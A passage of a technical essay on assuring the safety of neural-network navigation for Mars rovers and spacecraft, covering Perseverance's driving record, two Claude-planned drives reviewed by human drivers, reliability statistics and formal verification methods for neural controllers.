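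JPL's engineers raised the limit to 20 degrees and later to 24, and reduced the required gap under the belly from 25 to 20 cm. They first ran thousands of simulated drives to check that the changes were safe. The rover still stops if its measured tilt exceeds a separate limit of 25 degrees.

This episode is one of the few chances to compare the simulated trials with Mars, and the two agree. Every ENav failure that Daftry and colleagues saw in simulation was a timeout or a failure to find a path, and on Mars the planner also stopped instead of hitting something. Some of that safety came from margins that engineers chose for pure sand, which limited progress by ruling out firm slopes that the rover could climb.

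Some rocks caused damage although the rover had seen them. On sols 896, 897 and 899, steering motors faulted as the wheels turned into or out of position for a turn in place. The team concluded that in the first two cases the wheels were pushing against rocks that were mostly buried and held fast, with only a small tip above ground. A heightmap records only the exposed part of such a rock.

Such stalls could slam a motor's brakes shut while it was still turning, which damages both. Engineers allow each of these motors five such events in the whole mission, and one motor had three within 156 sols. They stopped driving until they had changed the motor settings. A yes-or-no safety property such as "never hit a rock" does not describe this kind of harm, which accumulates through contacts that are individually harmless, so a more suitable property would limit the total harm over the whole mission.

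### Sand, blank ground and glare

In late September 2024, Perseverance began to climb a slope of 15 to 20 degrees called Summerland Trail. Maimone and colleagues recall that the route planners had expected a simple climb, because the slope was moderate and the ground looked like loose soil that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. The ground turned out to be far less cohesive. Repeated drives ended early because of slip, even after the team raised the slip limits. The drivers tried going across the slope, driving backwards, and doing both at once. The rover eventually reached the northern side, where rocks stuck out of the ground, and got to the top after about three weeks.

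At Summerland Trail, experienced people compared the slope with similar ground from past drives and misjudged its grip. Such ground could also mislead the slip model of Chiu and colleagues, which learns partly from drivers' judgement.

At Midtoya, an area of bedrock that the scientists wanted to reach, the wheels slipped by more than 94 percent on slopes of around 20 degrees. At 94 percent slip, a rover advances six metres for every 100 metres its wheels turn. The rover measured its slip correctly and remained mobile, so the safety property held, but only because the science team gave up the target.

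The rover can measure slip only while visual odometry works. Visual odometry has succeeded 99.83 percent of the time over the mission, but it failed 34 times in three drives on one 75-metre stretch of blank, sandy-looking ground near Lookout Hill. Maimone and colleagues report that these were 42 percent of all failures up to sol 1710. These figures imply about 81 failures in some 48,000 attempts, or one attempt roughly every 0.9 metres. At that spacing, about 40 percent of attempts on the blank stretch failed, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere.

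For the third of these drives, the team switched off the standard protection against such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They relied on the firmness of the ground and on the rover's design specification that it can still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress. The exception was reasonable, but it depended on human judgement about the soil. Ground where visual odometry fails is also missing from the training data of a slip model like that of Chiu and colleagues, because it yields no slip values to learn from.

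Growing uncertainty about the rover's position also cuts long drives short. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a 655.8-metre drive over three sols, during which the uncertainty grew from zero to 32.92 metres. The software shrinks the keep-in zones by this amount on each side, so a corridor 60 metres wide would have closed by the end of that drive. In February 2026 the rover first corrected its position by matching its own images against an orbital map. The matching runs on a commercial processor with some faulty memory.

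Sunlight also limits the drives, because glare in the navigation cameras forces the team to park the rover by mid-afternoon when the route leads towards the Sun, Maimone explains in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026). For a conventional planner, glare mostly causes gaps in the map data, which are easy to recognise. A network that works directly on images could instead return a wrong answer with high confidence, unless its designers had trained it to recognise glare or added a separate check.

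In the worst outcome so far, Spirit's wheels broke through a thin crust into soft sand in 2009, and the rover never drove away. No camera could have shown the sand under the crust, and a geometric clearance check would have passed the ground above it. Perseverance would have some protection in such a place because it continually measures its slip and stops when the slip exceeds a limit, but this works only if the rover can still back out after it stops.

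### Two drives that Claude planned

Drivers on Earth still choose the waypoints, but in December 2025 JPL gave this task to a neural network, Anthropic's vision-language model Claude. According to JPL, Claude used high-resolution orbital images and slope data from elevation models to identify features such as boulder fields, outcrops and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

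Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed its draft, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers developed for the Spirit and Opportunity mission. The engineers ran the commands through the simulation they use every day, which checks more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

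Before the commands went to Mars, the human drivers made changes that Anthropic calls minor. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments.

JPL's announcement differs from Anthropic's account on two points. JPL says that the route was created without input from human route planners, and that the AI used the same imagery and data as those planners. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a good result, but its account is more believable because it is less flattering on both points.

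AutoNav was active between the waypoints. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating alternative paths, and JPL's map of the drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines. The drive took two and a half hours at about 98 metres per hour, close to the 93 metres per hour that Perseverance has averaged in AVOID_ALL mode.

Turning the orbital images into drives therefore involved four planners or safeguards: Claude, the simulation, the drivers and ENav. After two drives without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 78 percent at 95 percent confidence, and that figure applies to all four together. The rover never drove the uncorrected route, so the drives do not show whether it would have worked.

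The correction is more informative than the distance. If Claude had misjudged a boulder, ENav would probably have steered around it. But ENav's terrain analysis does not recognise loose sand, so the drivers' review was the main protection against the ripples. JPL could learn much more by counting the corrections over, for example, 200 planned routes and classifying each by what would have happened without it. If one route in ten contained a dangerous error and reviewers caught 95 percent of these, one route in 200 would still reach the rover with a dangerous error.

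The share of errors that reviewers catch might also change. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route. Safety should not suffer if most of that saving comes from typing fewer commands, but drivers may notice fewer ripples if they spend less time looking at the terrain. JPL could measure this by inserting routes with known errors among the ordinary ones and counting how many the drivers find.

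In August 2026, Loupia reported in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing an AI tool to prepare Perseverance's routes. The report describes a trial, not routine use, so the two December drives remain the evidence that can be assessed in detail.

### Neural controllers in orbit

Neural networks have controlled the motion of spacecraft more directly. On 30 October 2025, a network turned InnoCube, a shoebox-sized satellite built by the University of Würzburg with the Technical University of Berlin, from one orientation to another. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning (*LeLaR*, 2025). It commanded the reaction wheels, discs inside the satellite that turn it one way when they spin faster the other way. The team repeated the manoeuvres and compared the network with the satellite's conventional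 controller.

This is direct control, with the network's outputs going to the actuators, but the task is much simpler than driving. Ignoring the spin stored in the wheels, a rigid satellite obeys

$$J\dot{\omega} = \tau - \omega \times (J\omega)$$

where $\omega$ is its rate of rotation, $\tau$ the torque and $J$ a set of six numbers that describe how its mass is distributed. Engineers can measure those six numbers before launch. There is no ground to sink into and nothing nearby to hit, and if the network performs badly, the conventional controller can take over while the satellite tumbles harmlessly for a while. A rover that has sunk into sand gets no such second attempt. The experiment shows that a network trained in simulation can work on flight hardware when the simulator's physics is nearly complete. The physics of wheels on soil is not.

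Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide, flies inside the International Space Station by blowing air through nozzles. In the APIARY experiment on 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used a neural network to control the robot's position and orientation. The researchers trained the network in simulation with PPO, randomly varying the target positions and the robot's mass distribution, much as Orsula and colleagues varied gravity and sensor noise for their rover. Astrobee moves slowly in a padded cabin with astronauts nearby, so the researchers could accept a failure.

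*Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a more cautious use of a network on Astrobee. The planner looks for the best trajectory that satisfies a set of constraints, such as staying clear of obstacles. Because that problem is hard to solve directly, the solver starts from a guess, replaces the problem with a simpler one that is accurate near the guess, solves it, and repeats from the new solution until the answer stops changing. The network supplies only the initial guess, known as a warm start.

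Starting from the network's guess, the solver needed 60 percent fewer iterations for manoeuvres that involved rotation and 50 percent fewer when the obstacles were like those in the training data. A bad guess slows the solver down, but the solver still enforces the constraints before the robot moves.

MLNav divides the work in the same way and has the same side effect. Solvers of this kind find a good answer near the starting guess, so the network can influence which safe trajectory the robot takes. Flight experience with this arrangement proves nothing about rovers, but it shows that engineers have been willing to use it near people.

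### How far a rover would have to drive

JPL now expects Perseverance to last for up to 100 km of driving, and it tested the wheel and steering motors for 150 km to support that estimate. Motors wear out gradually, so one that survives 150 km will almost certainly survive 100 km. A planner can fail on any metre, so driving 100 km without a failure is weak evidence that it will drive the next 100 km without one.

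Suppose that a mission wants a 99 percent chance of driving 100 km without a disaster, and that disasters occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per kilometre. The chance of surviving a distance $d$ is then $e^{-\lambda d}$, so the rate must satisfy

$$\lambda \le \frac{-\ln 0.99}{100} \approx 0.0001 \text{ per km}$$

By the same reasoning as for clean simulated drives, showing this at 95 percent confidence takes a failure-free distance of

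$$D = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \times 100 \approx 29{,}800 \text{ km}$$

Perseverance has averaged about 8 km a year, so it would need some 3,700 years to drive the required distance of about 30,000 km. If one disaster occurred during the test, the required distance would rise to about 47,000 km.

By the same formula, a failure-free record alone supports a claim of 99 percent survival over only about 1/298 of the distance driven. The 34 km or so that ENav has steered therefore support that claim for the next 114 metres, less than the rover often drives in a day.

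Pooling the records of all of NASA's Mars rovers still gives only a rough estimate of how often a rover gets stuck for good. Sojourner, Spirit, Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance have driven a total of about 136 km, according to collectSPACE's list of distances, and only Spirit got permanently stuck. If one loss per 136 km were the true rate, a rover would have a 48 percent chance of surviving 100 km. But one event is too few to fix the rate, which could be as high as one loss every 29 km at 95 percent confidence. Perseverance's prospects are probably better, because its drivers have learned from Spirit and its software checks for wheel slip more often, but this is an engineering judgment that the distances alone can't establish.

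Butler and Finelli made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They were concerned with software such as aircraft controls, which typically must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours of testing, or some 340,000 years on one machine. The rover's requirement is much looser. At ENav's average speed, 29,800 km takes about 320,000 hours, which a few hundred computers could simulate in weeks if each ran in real time. The obstacle for rovers is the difference between simulated and real soil.

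Another of Butler and Finelli's arguments is more damaging to the idea of combining a network with a checker. If a network misses one hazard in 100 and a separate check also misses one in 100, the chance that both miss a hazard is one in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argued that separately written programs may fail on the same difficult inputs, and that showing their independence by experiment takes about as much testing as showing the final failure rate directly. Quite different methods failed together at Summerland Trail, where neither the people who chose the route nor the geometric terrain analysis recognised the loose soil.

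The usual reply is that distance is a poor measure of testing, since most kilometres contain nothing that could harm the rover. The overall rate can be written as

$$\lambda = \sum_i r_i\,p_i$$

where $r_i$ is how often the rover meets hazard $i$ per kilometre and $p_i$ is the chance that the planner fails when it does. Imagine that sand traps are the only serious hazard and that the rover meets one every 50 km. It will then meet about two in 100 km, so the planner may fail on no more than about 0.5 percent of them. Showing that takes about 600 traps without a failure. If each attempt covers 20 metres of a prepared test slope, the whole test is 12 km long instead of 29,800, and less than half the distance that JPL's ERNEST rover drove through the desert in March 2026.

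Feng, Sun and colleagues did something similar for self-driving cars in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They concentrated their simulated traffic on the moments that can lead to a crash, and reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The saving depends on knowing the values of $r_i$. If sand traps are three times as common as the engineers assumed, the same 600 tests support only 97 percent survival over 100 km. The failures on Mars also came in clusters rather than at a constant rate. Of the 81 visual odometry failures over 42 km, 34 occurred within 75 metres, so a long clean record on one kind of ground is weak evidence about the next kind.

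The sum also leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of. Varied tests can reveal some of these hazards, which more kilometres on familiar ground would mostly miss. But engineers have to choose what to vary, and Perseverance's team would have had little reason to list Summerland Trail as a difficult slope before the rover tried to climb it.

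## What can be proved about a network and the rover it drives

A proof covers only a model of the rover, so its value to a mission depends on how much of the rover and its surroundings the model includes. The network is the easiest part to model because engineers know its weights exactly.

### Bounds on a network's outputs

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Bassil's network is small enough that the calculation can be done by hand. Bassil did not print the trained weights, so the results below use the initial weights.

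Let the two inputs, $x$ and $y$, take any values from 0 to 1. The first hidden unit computes

$$h_0 = \sigma(0.17x + 0.33y + 0.10)$$

Both weights are positive, so the sum is lowest (0.10) when both inputs are 0 and highest (0.60) when both are 1. The sigmoid function always rises with its input, so $h_0$ lies between $\sigma(0.10) \approx 0.525$ and $\sigma(0.60) \approx 0.646$. In the same way, $h_1$ lies between 0.552 and 0.772, and $h_2$ between 0.666 and 0.781. Putting the lowest and then the highest hidden values into the output formulas gives

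$$0.831 \le o_0 \le 0.910, \qquad 1.752 \le o_1 \le 1.985$$

These limits hold for infinitely many inputs. They are also exact. Because every weight is positive, the input (0, 0) produces both minimums and the input (1, 1) produces both maximums.

The method is less precise when it subtracts one quantity from another. Suppose the two outputs set the speeds of the left and right wheels, so that their difference decides how sharply the rover turns. Subtracting the ranges puts $o_1 - o_0$ between 0.842 and 1.154. The true range, from 0.921 to 1.075, is about half as wide because both outputs depend on the same hidden values and cannot reach opposite extremes together, which interval arithmetic does not account for. Trained networks usually have both positive and negative weights, so the method loses some precision at every layer.

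The difference is always positive, so a rover wired this way would turn to the same side whatever its inputs. This is a theorem about the network, but it does not establish whether the rover hits anything. The same outputs would steer the rover clear of a rock on the outside of the curve and into one on the inside. To prove something about collisions, an engineer also has to state three things that Bassil's paper omits: what distance an input of 0.3 stands for, where the obstacles may be, and how far the rover moves when an output is 0.9.

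### Exact verifiers and fast ones

Most research on proving properties of networks concerns the activation function ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A toy network with two such units can calculate how strongly a rover should turn from its left and right distance readings, $l$ and $r$:

$$y = \max(0,\, r - l) + \max(0,\, l - r)$$

If both readings lie between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1, and each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic therefore gives an upper bound of 2 for $y$. The true maximum is 1, because the two differences cannot both be positive. So $y$ always stays below 1.5, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it. A method like this is called an incomplete verifier. Any proof it returns is valid, but a result of "unknown" may mean only that its bounds were too loose.

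A complete verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time. It splits the problem into cases according to which units are active. Within each case the network is linear, so linear programming can solve it exactly. If $r$ is at least $l$, the second unit outputs zero and $y = r - l$, which is at most 1. If $r$ is less than $l$, the limit is the same.

A network with $n$ undecided units may require checking $2^n$ cases. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to avoid most of the splitting into cases in practice. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, fixes these inconsistencies as it goes, and splits on a unit only when necessary.

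Current tools mostly replace each ReLU with straight lines that bound it. For a sum $v$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0, v)$ never exceeds $(v + 1)/2$. In the toy network this gives

$$y \le \frac{(r - l) + 1}{2} + \frac{(l - r) + 1}{2} = 1$$

This answer is exact without any splitting because the lines keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. In larger networks, the bounds from the lines are usually somewhat loose. The tool then uses a method called branch and bound, in which it splits one undecided unit into its two cases, bounds each case again, and repeats until it finds a proof or a counterexample.

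### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The classic test case is a set of 45 networks made for a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Because the inputs are few and have physical meanings, engineers can define useful properties over ranges of input values. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

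With 300 units there are up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. *Reluplex* could verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods, but its original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now solved all 186 standard problems about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property holds in 139 of the problems and fails in 47. For each failure, the tools provide a specific input that engineers can examine, which is often as useful as a proof.

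The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, which had from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. The networks used to steer or guide rovers fall within this size range. JPL's driving network for ERNEST has about 288,000 parameters and MLNav's has about 32 million.

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, however, because the questions about large networks cover tiny regions of input. The network with 138 million parameters classifies photographs, and some questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. Another set of questions concerns recognition of indoor objects by a robot whose camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance Perseverance covers in less than a thousandth of a second. Of the 100 cases in that set, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification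 could not change in 93 and found a counterexample in six.

In these questions, each pixel can vary separately between its lowest and highest value during the movement, so a counterexample may combine pixel values that no single camera position would produce.

Questions that cover a control system's entire range of states involve much smaller networks. One set of 12 questions uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. Three tools answered all 12, and half of the properties turned out to be false. Proving a property for a rover's whole working range would be a question of this kind, but ERNEST's network has 45 inputs.

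Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-place tool. Vibecheck, the second-place tool, answered 3,108 questions with none wrong. Its team built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that none exists is harder to check, so Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to output proofs that another program can confirm.

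Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a borderline property could be proved and still fail on a flight processor. Engineers can guard against this by proving the property with some margin.

### Following the vehicle step by step

In VerticalCAS, a related aircraft system, safe separation depends on how the aircraft moves as well as on the networks. In one test that Sasaki and colleagues describe, an aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below. The tools proved that the two stay at least 100 feet apart vertically if the pilot responds to each advisory with the middle one of the permitted accelerations. They found a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest, even though the permitted accelerations for several advisories range only from a quarter to a third of gravity.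 The networks are the same in both cases, so a proof about them alone could not have shown whether the aircraft would stay 100 feet apart.

Reachability analysis checks the closed loop of network and rover by calculating a set that contains every state the system could enter. It starts with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds. A network verifier bounds the commands that the network could issue anywhere in that set. A model of the vehicle, which accounts for slip and other disturbances, then gives a new set containing every state those commands could lead to before the next control step. If the new set does not touch an obstacle, the calculation moves on to the next step.

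Computers usually cannot represent the exact set of states a rover can reach, so they enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box. The proof is valid only if the box contains the whole set, and any excess carries over into the next step. Suppose a rover may be up to 1 metre to either side of its planned line, and at each step its network commands a sideways correction of half the error. The true error halves every time, reaching about 3 cm after five steps. A tool that tracks only the range of the correction, −0.5 to +0.5 metres, and not how it depends on the error, has to allow for an error of 1.5 metres after the first step and 7.6 metres after the fifth.

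Modern tools avoid this by representing each command as an approximate function of the state. But turning also creates excess. If a square set rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it is 41 percent wider. Enclosing each set in a new box makes this excess accumulate.

The 2026 competition for closed-loop verification tools shows what the methods can handle. The controllers in its 12 test problems have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. In the problem closest to rover driving, a robot must get around a single square obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds, from any position in a small starting square. The problem has two controllers, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points to make it easier to verify. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool,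 CROWN-Reach, had to divide the starting square into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. Designers who want a proof therefore do better to plan for it during training.

Long sequences of decisions remain difficult to verify. For a cart that balances a pole and makes 500 control decisions in ten seconds, only CORA produced a proof, and only for a starting set with 2.6 percent of the intended volume. No tool solved the full version of a 40-second spacecraft docking problem. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the problem's nonlinear safety condition, which compares the spacecraft's total speed with a limit that rises with its distance from the other craft. ERNEST's network updates twice a second at speeds up to 0.2 metres per second, so a 25-metre drive would take at least 250 steps.

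### Robots guided by lidar

In the examples so far, the network receives the robot's position directly. If the robot steers by lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions, a proof also needs a formula relating the robot's position to the lidar readings. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2019) derives one for a simulated robot among known obstacles with flat sides.

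For a flat wall, the connection is simple. If the wall stands at $x = 10$ metres and a beam points 60 degrees away from the perpendicular, the reading is

$$\frac{10 - x}{\cos 60^\circ} = 2\,(10 - x)$$

so the reading falls by two metres for each metre the robot moves closer. The formula changes only when the beam meets a different wall. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry therefore divided the floor into regions in which each beam always meets the same wall, and every reading is a linear function of position. They then searched the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLU units to find which regions the robot could move between. From this they calculated the starting positions from which it would never hit an obstacle.

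Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) applied closed-loop verification to a small racing car in *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*. The tools could handle about 40 lidar beams, compared with 1,081 in a typical scan. The researchers also drove the real car. The verification results predicted safe driving well where the surroundings resembled the model, but the real scanner produced faulty readings that the model did not include.

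Both studies depend on a map of the walls. On Mars, the rocks that matter most are not on any map. Perseverance detects them with cameras, and its images have no formula as simple as the one for the wall.

### A rover that steers in the dark

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies these ideas to a simulated rover. Its framework, RoVer-CoRe, avoids the camera problem by modelling only the error in the rover's estimate of its position and heading. The example comes from Endurance, a NASA concept for a rover that would drive long distances during the lunar night. Visual odometry is less accurate in the dark, and headlights restore its accuracy but use a lot of energy.

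In the model, the rover moves at a constant 1 metre per second, and a network trained to imitate a conventional planner controls only its turning. The headlights reset the error in the rover's estimated position and heading to zero. When they go off, the possible error grows by 10 cm per second in each horizontal direction and 0.02 radians per second in heading. After five seconds, the rover may be half a metre from its estimated position in either direction, and its heading may be off by almost six degrees.

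Lin and colleagues treat the network, the position estimate and the vehicle as one system whose only outside influence is the error. They then let the error take the worst possible value at every moment. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest obstacle, negative inside it. The value of a state is the smallest distance that the worst errors could bring about before the end of the period studied. In simplified form, the computer works backwards through time with the rule

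$$V(x, t) = \min\Big( l(x),\ \min_{u \in U(x,t)} V(x', t + \Delta t) \Big)$$

where $x'$ is the state the rover reaches from $x$ after turning at rate $u$ for a short time $\Delta t$. The set $U(x,t)$ contains every turning rate that the network might command, given the possible errors at that time. α,β-CROWN supplies it. If a rover is 1.2 metres from a rock, and one of the possible commands leads to a state with the value −0.1, the rover's present state also gets the value −0.1. States with a value of zero or less form the unsafe set. From any other state, no sequence of errors within the limits can cause a collision during the period.

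The computer stores these values on a grid with 100 points for each of the two position coordinates, the heading and the time. Bounding the network over the whole grid took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and computing the values took another 20 seconds. The unsafe set was consistently larger for the network than for the planner it imitated. The imitation was imperfect and the bounds on the network were loose, so part of the difference may not reflect any real danger.

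Lin and colleagues compared the result for the conventional planner with random simulation. They simulated 10,000 drives with random errors from each starting state on the grid and recorded the closest approach to an obstacle. The simulations missed many states that the proof had correctly identified as unsafe, because random errors tend to cancel out while the most dangerous ones push steadily in the same direction. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the drives, so a tester could easily have mistaken the stable result for a correct one. Any large simulated trial with sensor errors that are independent at each step would have the same weakness.

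The unsafe set also determines how long the lights can stay off. If the rover turns them on while it is outside the unsafe set for zero error, accurate estimates will keep it safe from then on. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated, for each state, the earliest moment at which growing errors could push the rover into that set. The lights have to come on just before this moment. In simulation, this rule prevented collisions from starting points that had led to collisions in the dark. It turned the lights on slightly earlier for the network than for the conventional planner, so the less dependable controller used more energy.

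RoVer-CoRe was also compared with NNV, a tool that follows sets forwards or backwards as described earlier. The test used a fixed error and one round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. Looking half a second ahead, NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's. At 2.5 seconds it was 3.2 times as large and filled 29 percent of the state space, compared with 9 percent for RoVer-CoRe's. A planner that had to stay out of NNV's set would be kept off a lot of usable ground because NNV overestimates the unsafe set.

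RoVer-CoRe avoids most of this excess because it keeps values on a fixed grid instead of enclosing one set after another. However, each extra variable multiplies the number of grid points. Adding speed and slip, with 100 points each, would make the grid 10,000 times larger, and the 30-minute calculation would take about 208 days. Halder, Majumder and colleagues (2025) write in *NeuroHJR* that computation time also grows exponentially with the number of obstacles. On a grid, though, each obstacle changes only the starting distances $l(x)$.

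Halder and colleagues avoid the grid by training a second network to approximate the values. That network satisfies the equation only approximately at its 13,000 training points, and nothing limits its error between them. One term in the training penalty is meant to keep the vehicle away from obstacles, but as printed it depends only on where the training points lie, so it cannot affect the weights. The evidence for safety is again simulation, in this case 50 runs.

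The RoVer-CoRe result is a proof about a neural rover controller, but three qualifications matter for a mission. The modelled rover never slips. It also never stops, which makes the analysis stricter than necessary, since a real rover can wait when its position is uncertain. Most importantly, the network's only inputs are the estimated position and heading. It learned to avoid obstacles in one fixed layout, so a different layout would need a new network and a new proof.

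### No formula for a dangerous rock

A verifier needs a precise definition of the situations a property covers. For ACAS Xu, "an intruder directly ahead" is defined by ranges for five numbers. Nobody can define "an image that contains a dangerous rock" this way, because the same rock produces different pixel values in morning light, in shadow and under dust. A formula that recognised the rock in all these conditions would largely remove the need for a network.

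One response is to use a second network that generates images. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems involving a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A generator produces each image from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs, and nine of the 13 tools answered all 60 questions about it. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so if it never learned to produce lens glare, they give no assurance about a drive towards the Sun.

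Verifying a network that works from a heightmap is more promising, because an obstacle in a heightmap can be defined, for example as a cell that rises 30 cm above the ground under the wheels. An engineer could ask whether MLNav's network always gives a high failure probability to a path that crosses such a cell. But a map 10 metres square with 10 cm cells has 10,000 heights, and proving a property over all possible maps would be far beyond the whole-range problems that the tools now solve.

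A practical compromise would be to describe the terrain with a few numbers. Two position coordinates, a width and a height are enough to describe a single rock on flat ground, and one proof could cover every such rock within given limits. Two rocks would need eight numbers, and real rock fields many more. Any faults in the heightmap would also carry over to the proof. The proof could not cover loose sand or the mostly buried rocks that damaged Perseverance's steering motors.

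### Ground that differs from the model

The vehicle model can be wrong even when the obstacles are represented correctly, and closed-loop results can be sensitive to the model. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, three tools proved that a network brings a pendulum into the required range within half a second, assuming the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which modeled the command as changing continuously, found a starting point from which the same network fails.

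Soil is the hardest part of a rover's drive to model. Engineers can treat slip as a disturbance that stays within a set limit. A larger limit makes the proof more likely to apply but harder to obtain. Perseverance is about 2.7 metres wide. If it could drift to either side by up to 10 percent of the distance driven, a proof for a six-metre path would need a gap of 3.9 metres between rocks. With a limit of 30 percent, the gap would have to be 6.3 metres, and in a dense rock field the rover might never be able to move.

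Shorter steps help, because over one metre the 30 percent slip limit adds only 60 cm to the gap. But the rover must also end each step where it can safely continue or stop, and a proof about one metre does not show that it will. No sensible limit would have covered the bedrock slopes at Midtoya, where Perseverance's wheels slipped by more than 94 percent.

### Statistical bounds on perception error

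The proof for the lunar rover assumes that its error never exceeds the stated limits. Lin and colleagues show one way to set such limits in another example, the taxiing aircraft. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images of the runway, and a simple formula sets the steering. The researchers measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. They then chose limits that covered a given share of those errors and checked whether the worst errors within the limits could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds.

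The original steering formula passed when the limits covered 99.68 percent of the observed errors, but failed at 99.7 percent. The analysis helped the researchers change two numbers in the formula to get versions that also passed at 99.7 percent.

The 99.68 percent figure applies to single images, so it is not the probability of a safe run. If the aircraft used one image per second, and each had an independent 0.32 percent chance of an error outside the limits, the chance that the errors on all 20 images stayed within them would be $0.9968^{20}$, or about 94 percent. An error outside the limits would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would no longer apply. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a confusing shadow affects many images in a row.

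Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, deals with both problems if the engineers treat a whole drive as one observation. They make $n$ test drives that played no part in training and record the largest error in each. They sort these $n$ values and take the $k$-th smallest as the limit, where

$$k = \lceil (n + 1)(1 - \delta) \rceil$$

The largest error on the next drive will then stay within the limit with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided that drive comes from the same source as the test drives. In that case, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n + 1$ drives, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$.

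With 99 drives and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is the 95th smallest error. For the lunar rover, whose error grows with time, the engineers could record each drive's largest ratio of actual to assumed error. If the 95th smallest ratio were 1.3, they would repeat the calculation with errors growing at 13 cm per second instead of 10. If the proof still works with these larger errors, the probability of a collision is at most 5 percent per drive, as long as the rest of the model is right.

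This works for a network of any size and for errors with any distribution. Guaranteeing a small failure probability takes many test drives, because $k$ cannot exceed $n$. A limit that fails on at most 0.2 percent of drives requires at least 499 test drives. Chiu and colleagues held out 35 sols when training their slip model. Even the largest error on those sols could support only a limit that holds on about 97 percent of later sols.

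The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of test drives that the engineers might have collected. With 99 drives and $\delta = 0.05$, the actual probability for a particular limit is typically between 93 and 97 percent. Engineers who need more confidence in the limit they calculated must make more drives or choose a larger limit.

Conformal prediction also requires the test drives to use the same controller as the mission. If the engineers change the steering or the headlight rule, the rover will take different paths, record different images and make different errors. The engineers then need new test drives, although the old limits may still be a reasonable first guess.

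### Terrain that nobody has tested

A safety proof for one layout of rocks stops applying when another rock appears. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recalculating the proof only in a region around the new obstacle and keeping the original network and proof everywhere else. If the original network is unsafe in that region, the method adjusts it there. It then checks that the vehicle can cross between the repaired region and the rest without losing its safety guarantee.

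In tests on four simulated problems with five new obstacles, the method restored a proof every time, in tens of seconds on average. Training a new network and proof from scratch failed in most cases and took 17 times as long when it succeeded. The repaired controllers lost 16 percent of their performance on average.

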